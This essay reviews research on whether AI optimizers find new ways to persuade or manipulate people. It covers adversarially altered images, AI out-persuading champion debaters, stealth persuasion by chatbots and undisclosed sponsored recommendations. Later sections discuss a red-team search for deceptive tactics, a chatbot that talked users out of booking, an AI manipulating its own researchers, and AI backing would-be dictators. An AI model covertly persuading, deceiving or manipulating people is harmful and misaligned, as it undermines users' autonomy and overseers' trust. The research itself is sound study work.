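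The narrower technique adds what looks like faint noise to make one picture seem more like a cat than its twin. This has no obvious precedent, and it is hard to see how a person could have done it by hand. A picture the size of those Veerabadran and colleagues used contains nearly 200,000 color values, and the right change to each depends on the others. The researchers chose the category and the maximum size of the change, but an optimizer computed the pattern. The flipped controls also show that the effect depends on the computed arrangement, not just the amount of change.

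At this level the altered pictures come closer to passing all three tests than anything the adversaries did in the games. They may also point to an unfamiliar weakness, since Veerabadran and colleagues attribute the effect to fine statistical regularities in natural images that people respond to without noticing. A sceptic could answer that psychologists have always known that faint cues tip a close decision. To see how much the computation adds, researchers could give skilled photo retouchers the same picture, the same target and the same limit on each color value. If the retouchers' versions worked equally well at ε = 16, the optimizer would only be automating an old craft at that level, but at ε = 2 the retouchers would probably not know what to change.

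It is much less clear that the altered pictures are attention exploits. The participants were already attending to the pictures because the researchers paid them to. They had to choose between two nearly identical pictures, so even a very weak influence could decide the answer. Someone scrolling through a feed can ignore both pictures, and can also judge them by their titles, faces and subjects. Looking slightly more like a cat also doesn't give people a reason to click on a picture of an omelet. Elsayed and colleagues suggested that a similar method might make a politician's photograph look more or less trustworthy, but Veerabadran and colleagues still regarded that as an open question five years later.

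Still, a small effect could matter if it carried over to a feed. Picking one version 52% of the time means odds of 52 to 48, or about 1.08 to 1. If an altered preview image raised the odds of a click by the same factor, a click rate of 5% would become about 5.4%. That 8% relative gain would be slightly larger than Meta's gain from AdLlama. The estimate generously assumes that the effect would be as strong on people choosing what to watch as it was on people looking for a cat in a picture of an omelet.

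A platform could easily test this by replacing the network that recognizes cats with one that predicts clicks and using it to compute small changes to some preview images. It would then show the original and altered versions to random groups of visitors. About 50,000 viewings of each version would give it an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the click rate from 5% to 5.4%. A third group should see the images with the pattern of changes flipped, to check whether people click simply because a picture looks slightly sharper. If the altered images got more clicks than the other versions, the platform would have a way to steer choices that no person designed and that visitors could not learn to spot by eye.

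## When AI out-persuades experts, does it use anything new?

Unlike the altered pictures, which may be new but barely affect people, language models now change people's minds in conversation more than champion debaters do. It isn't obvious, though, that they do anything the debaters don't.

### Four experiments against skilled persuaders

*AI SYSTEMS OUT-PERSUADE EXPERT HUMANS* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments on 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

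| Persuader | Number | Preparation | Shift compared with control (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 132 | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 |
| Top entrants in a persuasion tournament | 87 | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | About 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 |
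| AI | 6 models | Instructions to rely on information | 12.9 |

The AI beat the elite debaters by 4.6 points (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 6.1). The debaters, who included four world champions, had voted on which proposals to argue for, and the best performers could win up to £1,000. Even the most persuasive individual in the first two experiments, a coached debater, was 4 points below the AI's average.

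The coaching gave debaters a good opportunity to discover any new trick the AI was using. They could chat with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and see what it would have written at any point in their own earlier conversations. Grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's solutions later solved more puzzles, but the debaters improved by only 1.0 point, which could easily be chance. Their messages did become 19% longer and contain more factual claims. These results are consistent with the AI having no new trick, but also with it having one that people can't use themselves.

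### The AI at human speed

Before coaching, the debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds. The AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. At the debaters' pace, a reply of that length would have taken almost nine minutes.

In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues therefore added a constrained AI that waited about 92 seconds before each reply and wrote about as much as a debater. The models followed word limits only loosely, so the researchers reset each model's target every day:

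target = (E − p·M) / (1 − p)

E is the intended average length, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of conversations already collected. If E is 51 words and a model has averaged 60 over the first half of its conversations, its target for the rest is 42. The constrained AI ended up averaging 55 words.

The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters when it was constrained. They had trailed the unconstrained AI by 4.1 points but tied with the constrained one (a difference of 0.0, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to 1.6).

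The constraint also reduced the number of checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far each group shifted opinion. The relationship is logarithmic, so each doubling of claims goes with about the same gain. Without the constraint, the AI made about three times as many claims and shifted opinion 4.2 points more, or about 2.6 points per doubling.

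### A superhuman effect from an old technique

A superhuman effect, meaning one larger than any person can achieve, doesn't require a new technique. The most likely explanation here is that the AI did more of something persuaders already do. Ogilvy's 1963 book quotes a retailing scholar's rule that an advertisement's chance of success rises with the number of relevant facts in it. In 1994 the anthropologist Eugenie Scott coined the term "Gish gallop" for making more claims in a debate than an opponent has time to answer, naming it after a creationist who was known for it. Competitive debaters themselves train to produce a lot of evidence quickly.

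The results suggest that an unknown technique could have only a limited effect. Hackenburg and colleagues ran a regression like the one in the mug-shot study, with the number of claims as the known factor. After controlling for the number of claims, they found that people were 0.9 points less persuasive than the AI when the data excluded the constrained AI, and 1.4 points more persuasive when the data included it. Neither difference is reliably distinguishable from zero. But the interval for the first estimate includes an unexplained AI advantage of up to 3.0 points, and controlling for claims could also hide the effect of a tactic that accompanies them.

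The constrained AI tied with the debaters, which is separate evidence that the models hadn't found a short phrase or opening move that works unusually well. They could have used one in 55 words, and should then have won. The tie isn't evidence against a trick that needs a long message or an instant reply.

*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) gives further reason to think that AI persuades mainly through evidence. The researchers had an AI argue with people about a conspiracy theory they believed. The standard version lowered belief by 10.9 points out of 100. A version told to avoid facts and reasoned argument used more stories and appeals to empathy, and it lowered belief by only 3.8 points. The researchers suggest that people might do about as well as the AI if they could supply comparable evidence, but hardly anyone knows the details of every theory a stranger might bring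 up.

### Raising money for charity

The fourth experiment measured donations instead of opinions. Hackenburg and colleagues gave each participant a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation with an AI or with one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the same charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence, about three times as much.

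This advantage may not come from the number of claims. An earlier study, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), tested eight strategies and found dense information less effective at getting people to act. The researchers therefore told the AI to explain what a donation would achieve. Charities have long done this. From 1946, for example, Americans could pay the charity CARE to send a food parcel to a family in Europe, so they knew what their money bought.

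Participants rated the AI above the canvassers on all seven mechanisms the researchers asked about, including getting people to make a specific plan and leading them from small commitments to larger ones. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that people who feel convinced may give high ratings to everything. The donation experiment also didn't include a constrained AI, so it can't show whether the AI would keep its advantage at human speed.

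Neither the effects on ratings nor the effects on donations lasted well. When 2,782 participants from the first three experiments rated the proposals again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, participants received another £1, and their earlier conversation made no detectable difference to how much they gave.

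### What the experiments could have missed

The researchers chose the AI's strategy, which came from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025). That study assigned models one of eight strategies at random and compared the results, so it could only pick the best of eight human ideas. Nobody rewarded the models for inventing anything, whereas the Old Bailey prosecutors were rewarded in training for changing a juror's mind. The experiments with debaters and canvassers therefore show how well AI carries out a strategy that people gave it, and would have revealed a new one only by luck.

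Noticing a new tactic would also have required someone to look for it. Hackenburg and colleagues counted claims and measured features such as hedging and emphatic words, none of which would identify an unfamiliar tactic. Outsiders can't easily search for one either, because the UK AI Security Institute, which supported the research, doesn't share such transcripts, and the researchers released only 24 examples. The researchers could ask the debaters, who read many of the AI's replies, whether any reply used a tactic they had never seen.

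The number of claims doesn't explain everything either. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies a rise from about 3 to 4.6. They tied with an AI that made about 12. If the difference between the two versions of the AI came only from the number of claims, at 2.6 points per doubling, the debaters should have lost by about 3.6 points. Either they did something else well, or the constraint weakened the AI in some way besides reducing its claims.

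One possibility is that long, instant replies persuaded people partly by revealing that they were talking to an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which every participant talked to an AI, but some believed it was a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw no point in trying to convince it. The constraint made Hackenburg and colleagues' AI seem more human, by 7.5 points on their rating scale, so participants may have begun to argue back.

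Researchers could reduce the number of claims without changing the speed. Costello, Pennycook and Rand came close when they told one version of their AI to be brief. It wrote half as many words and made a third fewer claims, but it lowered belief at least as much as the standard version. This result is compatible with an effect of 2.6 points per doubling of claims, because making a third fewer claims should then weaken the effect by only about 1.5 points, and their experiment could reliably detect only differences of 6 or 7.

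Even if claims do cause the persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues can't tell why. Each claim may add a little, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular listener. If each claim had a 5% chance of being that argument, 12 claims would include it 46% of the time and 37 claims 85% of the time. Listeners may also take a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing the claims. Psychologists showed in 1984 that people do this when an issue doesn't affect them much.

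Only the last explanation clearly describes an exploit. A person who changes their mind because of a true and relevant fact is responding to the worth of what was offered. But participants in these experiments were bad at telling whether the facts were true. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated with whether people thought their partner had lied (r = 0.05), and the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that models could raise belief in conspiracy theories as well as lower it, but that they were much worse at raising it when told to use only accurate information. So false claims can exploit people's difficulty in checking what they read, but liars have always exploited that difficulty.

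### Does a superhuman rate count as new?

One could still argue that the AI's speed is new. No earlier persuader could read what a person had just typed and reply within a second with a page of specific claims. Thirty-seven claims in 14 minutes is about one every 23 seconds, and the listener also has to write replies in that time. People can think about and answer three claims in a conversation, but with 37 they may have to let most of them pass. Patent examiners would normally dismiss this as scaling up, but beating world champions at persuasion is arguably an unexpected result.

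The main objection is that people responded to the higher rate as expected. Persuasion rose with the logarithm of the number of claims for both human and AI persuaders, so the unconstrained AI gained about what you would expect from extending the human trend. The data show no sign of a threshold beyond which people give up and agree. The AI's effect also faded no faster than the human persuaders' effect. It might have faded faster if the AI had simply overwhelmed its listeners, because opinions that people form without much thought tend not to last.

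People may be able to match this rate. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-written text out of the human conversations, so debaters who had spent hours on research had to type every answer afresh. A team with a good file of prepared replies could have sent far more claims. Much of the effect also doesn't depend on fast replies. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, conversations were 41–52% more persuasive than a single fixed message, so the fixed message had about two thirds of a conversation's effect. A leaflet can also deliver a page of facts at once, although it can't respond to the reader.

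For now the objection seems stronger. The rate of delivery is new, but so far people have responded to it as we would expect from the old tactic. A better experiment would vary length and speed separately, so that some people get long replies after a wait and others get short ones at once. It would also let teams of debaters paste from their notes. If long, instant replies persuaded far more than length and speed do separately, the case for novelty would be much stronger.

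### Eight weeks of hidden argument

In the persuasion described so far, participants knew they were discussing a policy with someone who disagreed. A chatbot that people use every day could instead slip its arguments into ordinary help. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this with 3,160 people. One group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

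Eight weeks of hidden argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

AI can persuade people effectively even when they know it is trying to. When Costello, Pennycook and Rand told participants beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, it still lowered belief by 9.1 points. Psychologists have argued since at least the 1970s that people resist more when they know someone is trying to persuade them, and *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) builds on that research.

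The two groups also differed in how much argument they received, so the result doesn't show that concealment makes arguments weaker. The hidden version argued only when the user raised the policy, and most people seldom ask a chatbot about economic policy. If the topic came up for one user in ten, and the hidden arguments affected those users as strongly as the open conversation would have, the average effect would be 0.036 standard deviations, almost exactly what Velez and colleagues measured. The effect also had up to eight weeks to fade, and the effects that Hackenburg and colleagues measured shrank substantially over several months.

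Shopping avoids the problem of rare opportunities to persuade, because a customer who asks for a book has already raised the topic. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, chatbots promoted sponsored books, with a large effect, to people who didn't know that any were sponsored. Hidden influence may therefore depend mostly on whether the relevant topic comes up. Researchers could isolate the effect of concealment by having two chatbots raise the same policy equally often, with the same arguments, while only one announces its aim.

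The eight-week experiment is weak evidence against a hidden technique so powerful that a few passing remarks would persuade people, since nobody had trained the chatbot to find one. It also shows how much the other experiments depend on attention that researchers paid for. Velez and colleagues point out that chatbots can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation, so survey experiments probably overstate the political risk. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, similarly argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. Hackenburg and colleagues' AI didn't have to win its listeners' attention, because they were paid about £12 an hour to stay.

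## What can be inferred about more capable AI?

Nearly all the tactics that optimizers have used on people so far are old. This may be because few new ones remain to be found, in which case more capable AI will mostly use familiar tactics better. Or it may be because nobody has searched hard enough, in which case a stronger system will find tactics that no debater or copywriter would recognize.

### Is there anything left to find?

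The case for expecting unfamiliar exploits depends on three assumptions: people have weaknesses that no persuader has used, a stronger search could find them, and the search would get feedback clear enough to distinguish success from failure. The altered pictures in the laboratory suggest that such weaknesses exist, since they nudge people's choices through pixel patterns that nobody could have worked out by hand. Whether a search could find stronger ones depends mostly on how easily candidate exploits can be tested.

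The opposing argument is that people have already searched extensively for better ways to persuade. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) points out that whole careers, industries and academic fields have worked on refining persuasion, so language models may not improve on the best messages people can write. A reader's comment under the online essay *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that natural selection has refined persuasion for even longer. Because persuading others has long affected reproductive success, the commenter reasoned, the human mind is much better adapted to persuasion than to mathematics. The commenter therefore guessed that AI would surpass people in mathematics long before it surpassed them in persuasion. AI has since beaten champion debaters, which counts against the guess, but it seems to have won by using more facts rather than new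 tactics.

Evolution also shaped listeners. People who believed every liar would have lost food and allies, so we should expect some resistance to any trick that another person could easily play. This is a good reason to doubt that a simple sentence could make anyone obey, but it doesn't apply to techniques that no person could carry out, such as setting 200,000 pixel values or keeping up forty consistent false identities for a year.

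Long practice also fails to reveal small effects. Suppose a salesman sees 1,000 customers a year and sells to 5% of them. A trick that raised the rate to 5.4% would bring him four more sales, but chance alone moves his yearly total by about seven in either direction, so he would never notice. A website with enough visitors would detect the difference. People have therefore probably found the strong, simple tactics through practice and missed many weak or complicated ones. Ten weak tricks that each raised sales by 8% would together more than double sales if their effects multiplied, though nobody has shown that they would.

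*levels of superpersuasion*, a blog post that ranks how persuasive an AI might become, gives reasons to expect diminishing returns. Hypnotists know some rough principles, such as choosing suggestible people and calming them down, but they can't hypnotize just anyone at any time. The psychologist B. F. Skinner expected advances in behavioral science to make control of whole populations common and dangerous, but the science turned out to be too hard. His failed forecast should make us cautious about similar ones, although he couldn't run experiments on millions of people a day.

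### Persuasion carried further, and inputs that bypass reasons

The blog post's levels include two different kinds of power. One is a stronger form of recognizable persuasion, like that of a charismatic leader who could speak privately to everyone and choose the argument that suits each person. The other resembles an adversarial example for a neural network, an input that makes people act without giving them a reason to. In the extreme case, a burst of noise would make someone's arm move.

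The experiments with debaters and canvassers show that recognizable persuasion can exceed what experts achieve, but they are not evidence that a meaningless string of words could control anyone. The evidence about adversarial exploits comes from altered pictures, and Veerabadran and colleagues found that their effects were small.

Someone attacking a network also has advantages that a persuader lacks. The attacker can read the network's internal numbers and start over with a fresh copy after each failure, whereas a person remembers the last attempt and can leave. *levels of superpersuasion* compares persuading a person to attacking a computer when you can see only its screen. Two machines may show the same pixels while one runs Linux and the other Windows, and an attack on one will generally fail on the other. Similarly, two people may give the same answer for different reasons, and a conversation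 reveals little about what their brains are doing.

The same post argues that intelligence can't always make up for a narrow channel, since even a far superhuman chess program would lose to a mediocre player if it had only half its pieces. A text-only chatbot may be similarly limited. But AI can already produce images, sound and video, and a system that advises someone every day has much more to work with than one limited to a single conversation.

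The post's author would be surprised if more capable AI became anything beyond a charismatic leader who can reach everyone. That seems reasonable on present evidence, though the evidence against adversarial exploits is mostly that nobody has produced a strong example.

### Why finding little so far settles little

Suppose there is an even chance that some system now in use relies on a new exploit, and that researchers would notice such a case with probability d. If they have noticed none, the probability becomes

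0.5(1 − d) / (0.5(1 − d) + 0.5) = (1 − d) / (2 − d)

If researchers would notice a new exploit 90% of the time, finding none lowers the probability that one exists from 50% to 9%. If they would notice it only 20% of the time, finding none lowers it only to 44%. The 20% figure is probably closer to the truth, because platforms keep their logs private and researchers usually sort tactics into lists that have no place for a new one.

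Forecasts about more capable AI depend instead on whether people have a serious weakness that nobody has identified. Suppose again that the chance is even. If there is such a weakness, today's optimizers might have had a 10% chance of finding it, and researchers a 20% chance of noticing that they had. The chance of a confirmed case by now would then be 2%, so the lack of one lowers the probability that the weakness exists only from 50% to 49.5%.

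This doesn't make the weakness likely. Someone who starts at 5% and applies the 20% detection rate ends at about 4%, so the final estimate depends almost entirely on the starting one. A confirmed case like the altered pictures wouldn't change the estimate much, because we might expect a few weak effects whether or not people have serious weaknesses of the same kind.

### A discovery that was cheap to check

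In mathematics, AI has already found something that experts had missed for decades. The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, concerns maps that use polynomial formulas to turn one list of numbers into another. The Jacobian determinant measures how such a map stretches or shrinks the space around each point. If the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, two different points that are close enough together never land in the same place. The conjecture was that no two different points would then land in the same place, however far apart, so the map could always be reversed.

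In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that he had found using the company's model Fable 5 (Monash Lens, *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*). It maps three complex numbers to three others, and Tao (2026) writes out its formulas in three lines in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*. The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, yet it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0).

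Blind trial and error would almost certainly have failed to find this map, because 1,329 coefficients of the determinant have to vanish and three general polynomials of degree seven have only 360 coefficients to adjust. But the map, like AlphaZero's queen sacrifice, is a new combination of familiar parts. A cubic polynomial with three different roots splits into a linear factor and a quadratic factor in three ways, and Tao rebuilds the map from that fact.

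The counterexample weakens the argument that experts who have searched for a long time must have found all the short answers. But a mathematical search has an advantage over a search for exploits, because a model can discard a wrong formula without testing it on people. Anyone can confirm the counterexample with a page of algebra, and Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, had proof software check it on the day of the announcement. To find out whether a way of persuading people works, a model has to try it on them or predict how they would react.

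### The cost of practicing on people

Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, generally limited conversations between a person and an AI persuader to ten minutes. Ten minutes of a person's time costs $2 at $12 an hour, the rate Reznik and colleagues paid people to judge their pictures. Suppose two tactics differ by 1 point on a 100-point scale, and individual changes of opinion have a standard deviation of 20 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 6,300 people for each tactic, at a total cost of about $25,000. A thousand such comparisons would cost about $25 million. They would measure only what people believed a few minutes later.

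Pictures are cheaper to test, but the total cost can still be high. Reznik and colleagues used a search method that needs a network's answers but not its internal numbers, and tried 22 candidates in each generation for up to 500 generations, or up to 11,000 candidates per picture. Their human participants made about 200 judgments in 20 minutes, at about two cents per judgment. A network outputs a precise probability every time, but a researcher needs about 400 human judgments to estimate the share of people who see a lion to within 5 percentage points. Running the whole search on people could therefore cost $88,000 for one picture.

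Large platforms avoid most of these costs because they don't have to pay users to react. The platforms can easily measure clicks, purchases and likes, but they have to wait months to learn whether someone's convictions have changed, and may never find out why. If optimizers find new exploits, the first will probably affect quick, visible responses such as clicks, and exploits that cause lasting changes in belief or loyalty will probably come later, if at all.

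### How far simulated people help

An AI can practice much more easily on a surrogate, a model that stands in for a person, than on real people. The adversaries that steered people's choices in simple games practiced this way. Language models can now play the listener in a conversation, but they are easier to persuade than people are.

*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) compares simulated customers with real customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, using 2,790 conversations with an AI sales agent. Given the real conversation up to a certain point, a language model wrote the customer's next message, and another model classified both that message and the real one. For customers who eventually paid, the simulation was nearly right. Among those who didn't, 25.1% of the real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of the simulated ones. After a sales pitch, 75% of simulated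 customers weighed the offer, compared with 45% of real ones.

An optimizer trained on these simulated customers would learn to apply pressure, because they respond to a pitch by asking about the price when a real person would say "not now" and leave. Chen also told the simulator that its customers could be bored or impatient. This reduced the average error but made the simulator too reluctant when it played people who had actually bought. One company's customers may not be typical, and the classifier may have misread some curt replies, though a different classifier gave a similar result.

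Surrogates can also make a good method look bad. *DiPS* (2026) describes software for persuading residents to evacuate. The software worked with human volunteers playing the residents but did worse with simulated residents. A search that relied on the simulation might have rejected it.

Moore and colleagues built a more careful simulation. Their program divides each message into separate claims, uses them to adjust the probabilities of several connected beliefs, and then has a language model write a reply. A language model rated how human the conversations seemed, giving this program 81 out of 100, real people 80, and an ordinary simulated listener 65. But the design limits the search for new exploits because each simulated person responds to logic, emotion or authority, a division that goes back to Aristotle. An optimizer could learn which of the three to use on whom, but any other weakness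 it found would be a weakness of the program rather than of people.

A surrogate trained on records of behavior, like the one in the game experiments, could capture human weaknesses that nobody has named. But the records don't show how people react to a tactic nobody has tried, so the surrogate's predictions about new tactics are guesses. The networks that Reznik and colleagues tested predicted people's answers less accurately on pictures built around the network being tested than on pictures built to make other networks disagree. A surrogate may therefore be least reliable on the inputs that a search using it produces.

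One precaution is to test the optimizer on models it didn't train with. The persuader in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) passed such a test. *MIMESIS* (2026) trains agents on simulated users and tests them on a panel of nine others, but it warns that simulators from different companies may share the same biases, and it leaves testing on people to future work.

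A determined company could alternate between simulated and real conversations. It might run a million simulated conversations, try the most promising tactics in 2,000 real ones, retrain the surrogate on the results, and repeat this 50 times. At $2 each, the 100,000 real conversations would cost $200,000, which any large AI company could afford. Sample size is a bigger obstacle than cost, because 2,000 conversations per round can reveal a strong new tactic but would miss most weak ones.

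### Searching for manipulation in order to resist it

Some AI safety researchers have proposed running such a search on purpose, so that people can prepare. One AI would earn rewards for convincing people of false statements. A second would study the conversations that worked and describe each technique clearly enough that a person could check a text for it. A third would learn to detect those techniques and warn people about them, which would force the first AI to look for others. The company running the search would use the detector to screen its chatbots and would never release the AI that had learned to deceive.

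The detector could also learn which features of an answer are associated with deception. Suppose a certain way of structuring an argument is three times as common in deceptive answers as in honest ones, and 5% of all answers are deceptive. An answer with that structure then has about a 14% chance of being deceptive, which justifies checking it more closely but not calling it deceptive.

The search would at least provide better evidence than waiting for somebody to notice a new exploit. If a strong optimizer with plenty of real conversations found only old tactics, that would be strong evidence that there are no easy new ones.

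The main danger is that the search might succeed and produce a list of tactics that reliably deceive people. Such a list would be valuable to fraudsters and propagandists, and later AI models might learn it from published reports. A company can fix a software flaw by sending everyone an update, but there may be no quick way to teach billions of people to resist a new trick. Critics compare the search to gain-of-function research, in which biologists make viruses more dangerous to study them. The deceptive AI could also manipulate the researchers running the experiment.

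Detectors have limits too. When researchers filtered lies out of a booking chatbot's training data, it learned to talk users out of booking instead. An AI trained to avoid a list of techniques might likewise switch to one the list omits. If a technique works but nobody can describe it, as may be true of altered pixels, only a detector that people can't fully check would catch it.

Researchers could reduce the danger by starting with choices that don't matter, such as which of two squares to press, and by publishing how hard the search was without publishing what it found. Limiting how fast and how much an AI writes might also weaken some tactics that nobody has identified. When Hackenburg and colleagues made their AI write at human speed and length, it lost its advantage over coached debaters.

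### What planning adds

Evidence from recommenders doesn't transfer easily to AI that makes plans. A recommender chooses from a catalog based on how people have reacted before. Even one trained to bring users back the next day mostly applies patterns it learned in training. A recommender can't ask a question, write to someone's colleague or work out a new approach when the old one fails.

A planning system can consider several actions, predict where each would lead, and revise its plan when something goes wrong. If it wanted a reluctant official to sign a permit, it might find out whom she trusts, spend a month helping that person, and then ask for an introduction. People have long used each of these steps, but no feed could carry out the whole plan. The lack of strange new tactics in feeds therefore gives little reassurance about planning systems. The harm that feeds do is also weak evidence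 that planning systems will set out to manipulate anyone.

### Old tactics at superhuman scale

An old tactic can become dangerous if software sharply reduces the labor it requires. A con artist who spends 20 hours on each target can work on about 100 people a year. Software could hold a million such conversations at once, and if only one in a thousand succeeded, there would still be a thousand victims.

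*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* applies similar reasoning to political power. Some people with ordinary abilities have become dictators, so an AI could back many ambitious people at once and focus on those who made progress. It could also focus on a few especially useful targets, such as the heads of AI companies. The essay cites users who damaged their lives after long conversations with chatbots as evidence that people are easy to sway, though it acknowledges that these users were probably more mentally ill than average.

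*levels of superpersuasion* replies that famous persuaders depended on their circumstances. Rasputin, for example, gained influence over Russia's imperial family largely because they believed he could heal their son. An AI could partly overcome this limit by making many attempts. If each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of success and they were independent, a thousand attempts would give a 63% chance that at least one succeeded. But they wouldn't be independent, because they would compete with one another and exposing one would put people on guard against the rest.

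*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* also raises the possibility that AI-written messages on both sides of an argument will cancel out. That could happen in an election where both parties can afford the same tools. It is much less likely with fraud, because nobody is paying for a chatbot to argue against the scammer. Banks can still delay an unusual transfer to give the victim time to ask someone else, whether a person or a machine did the persuading.
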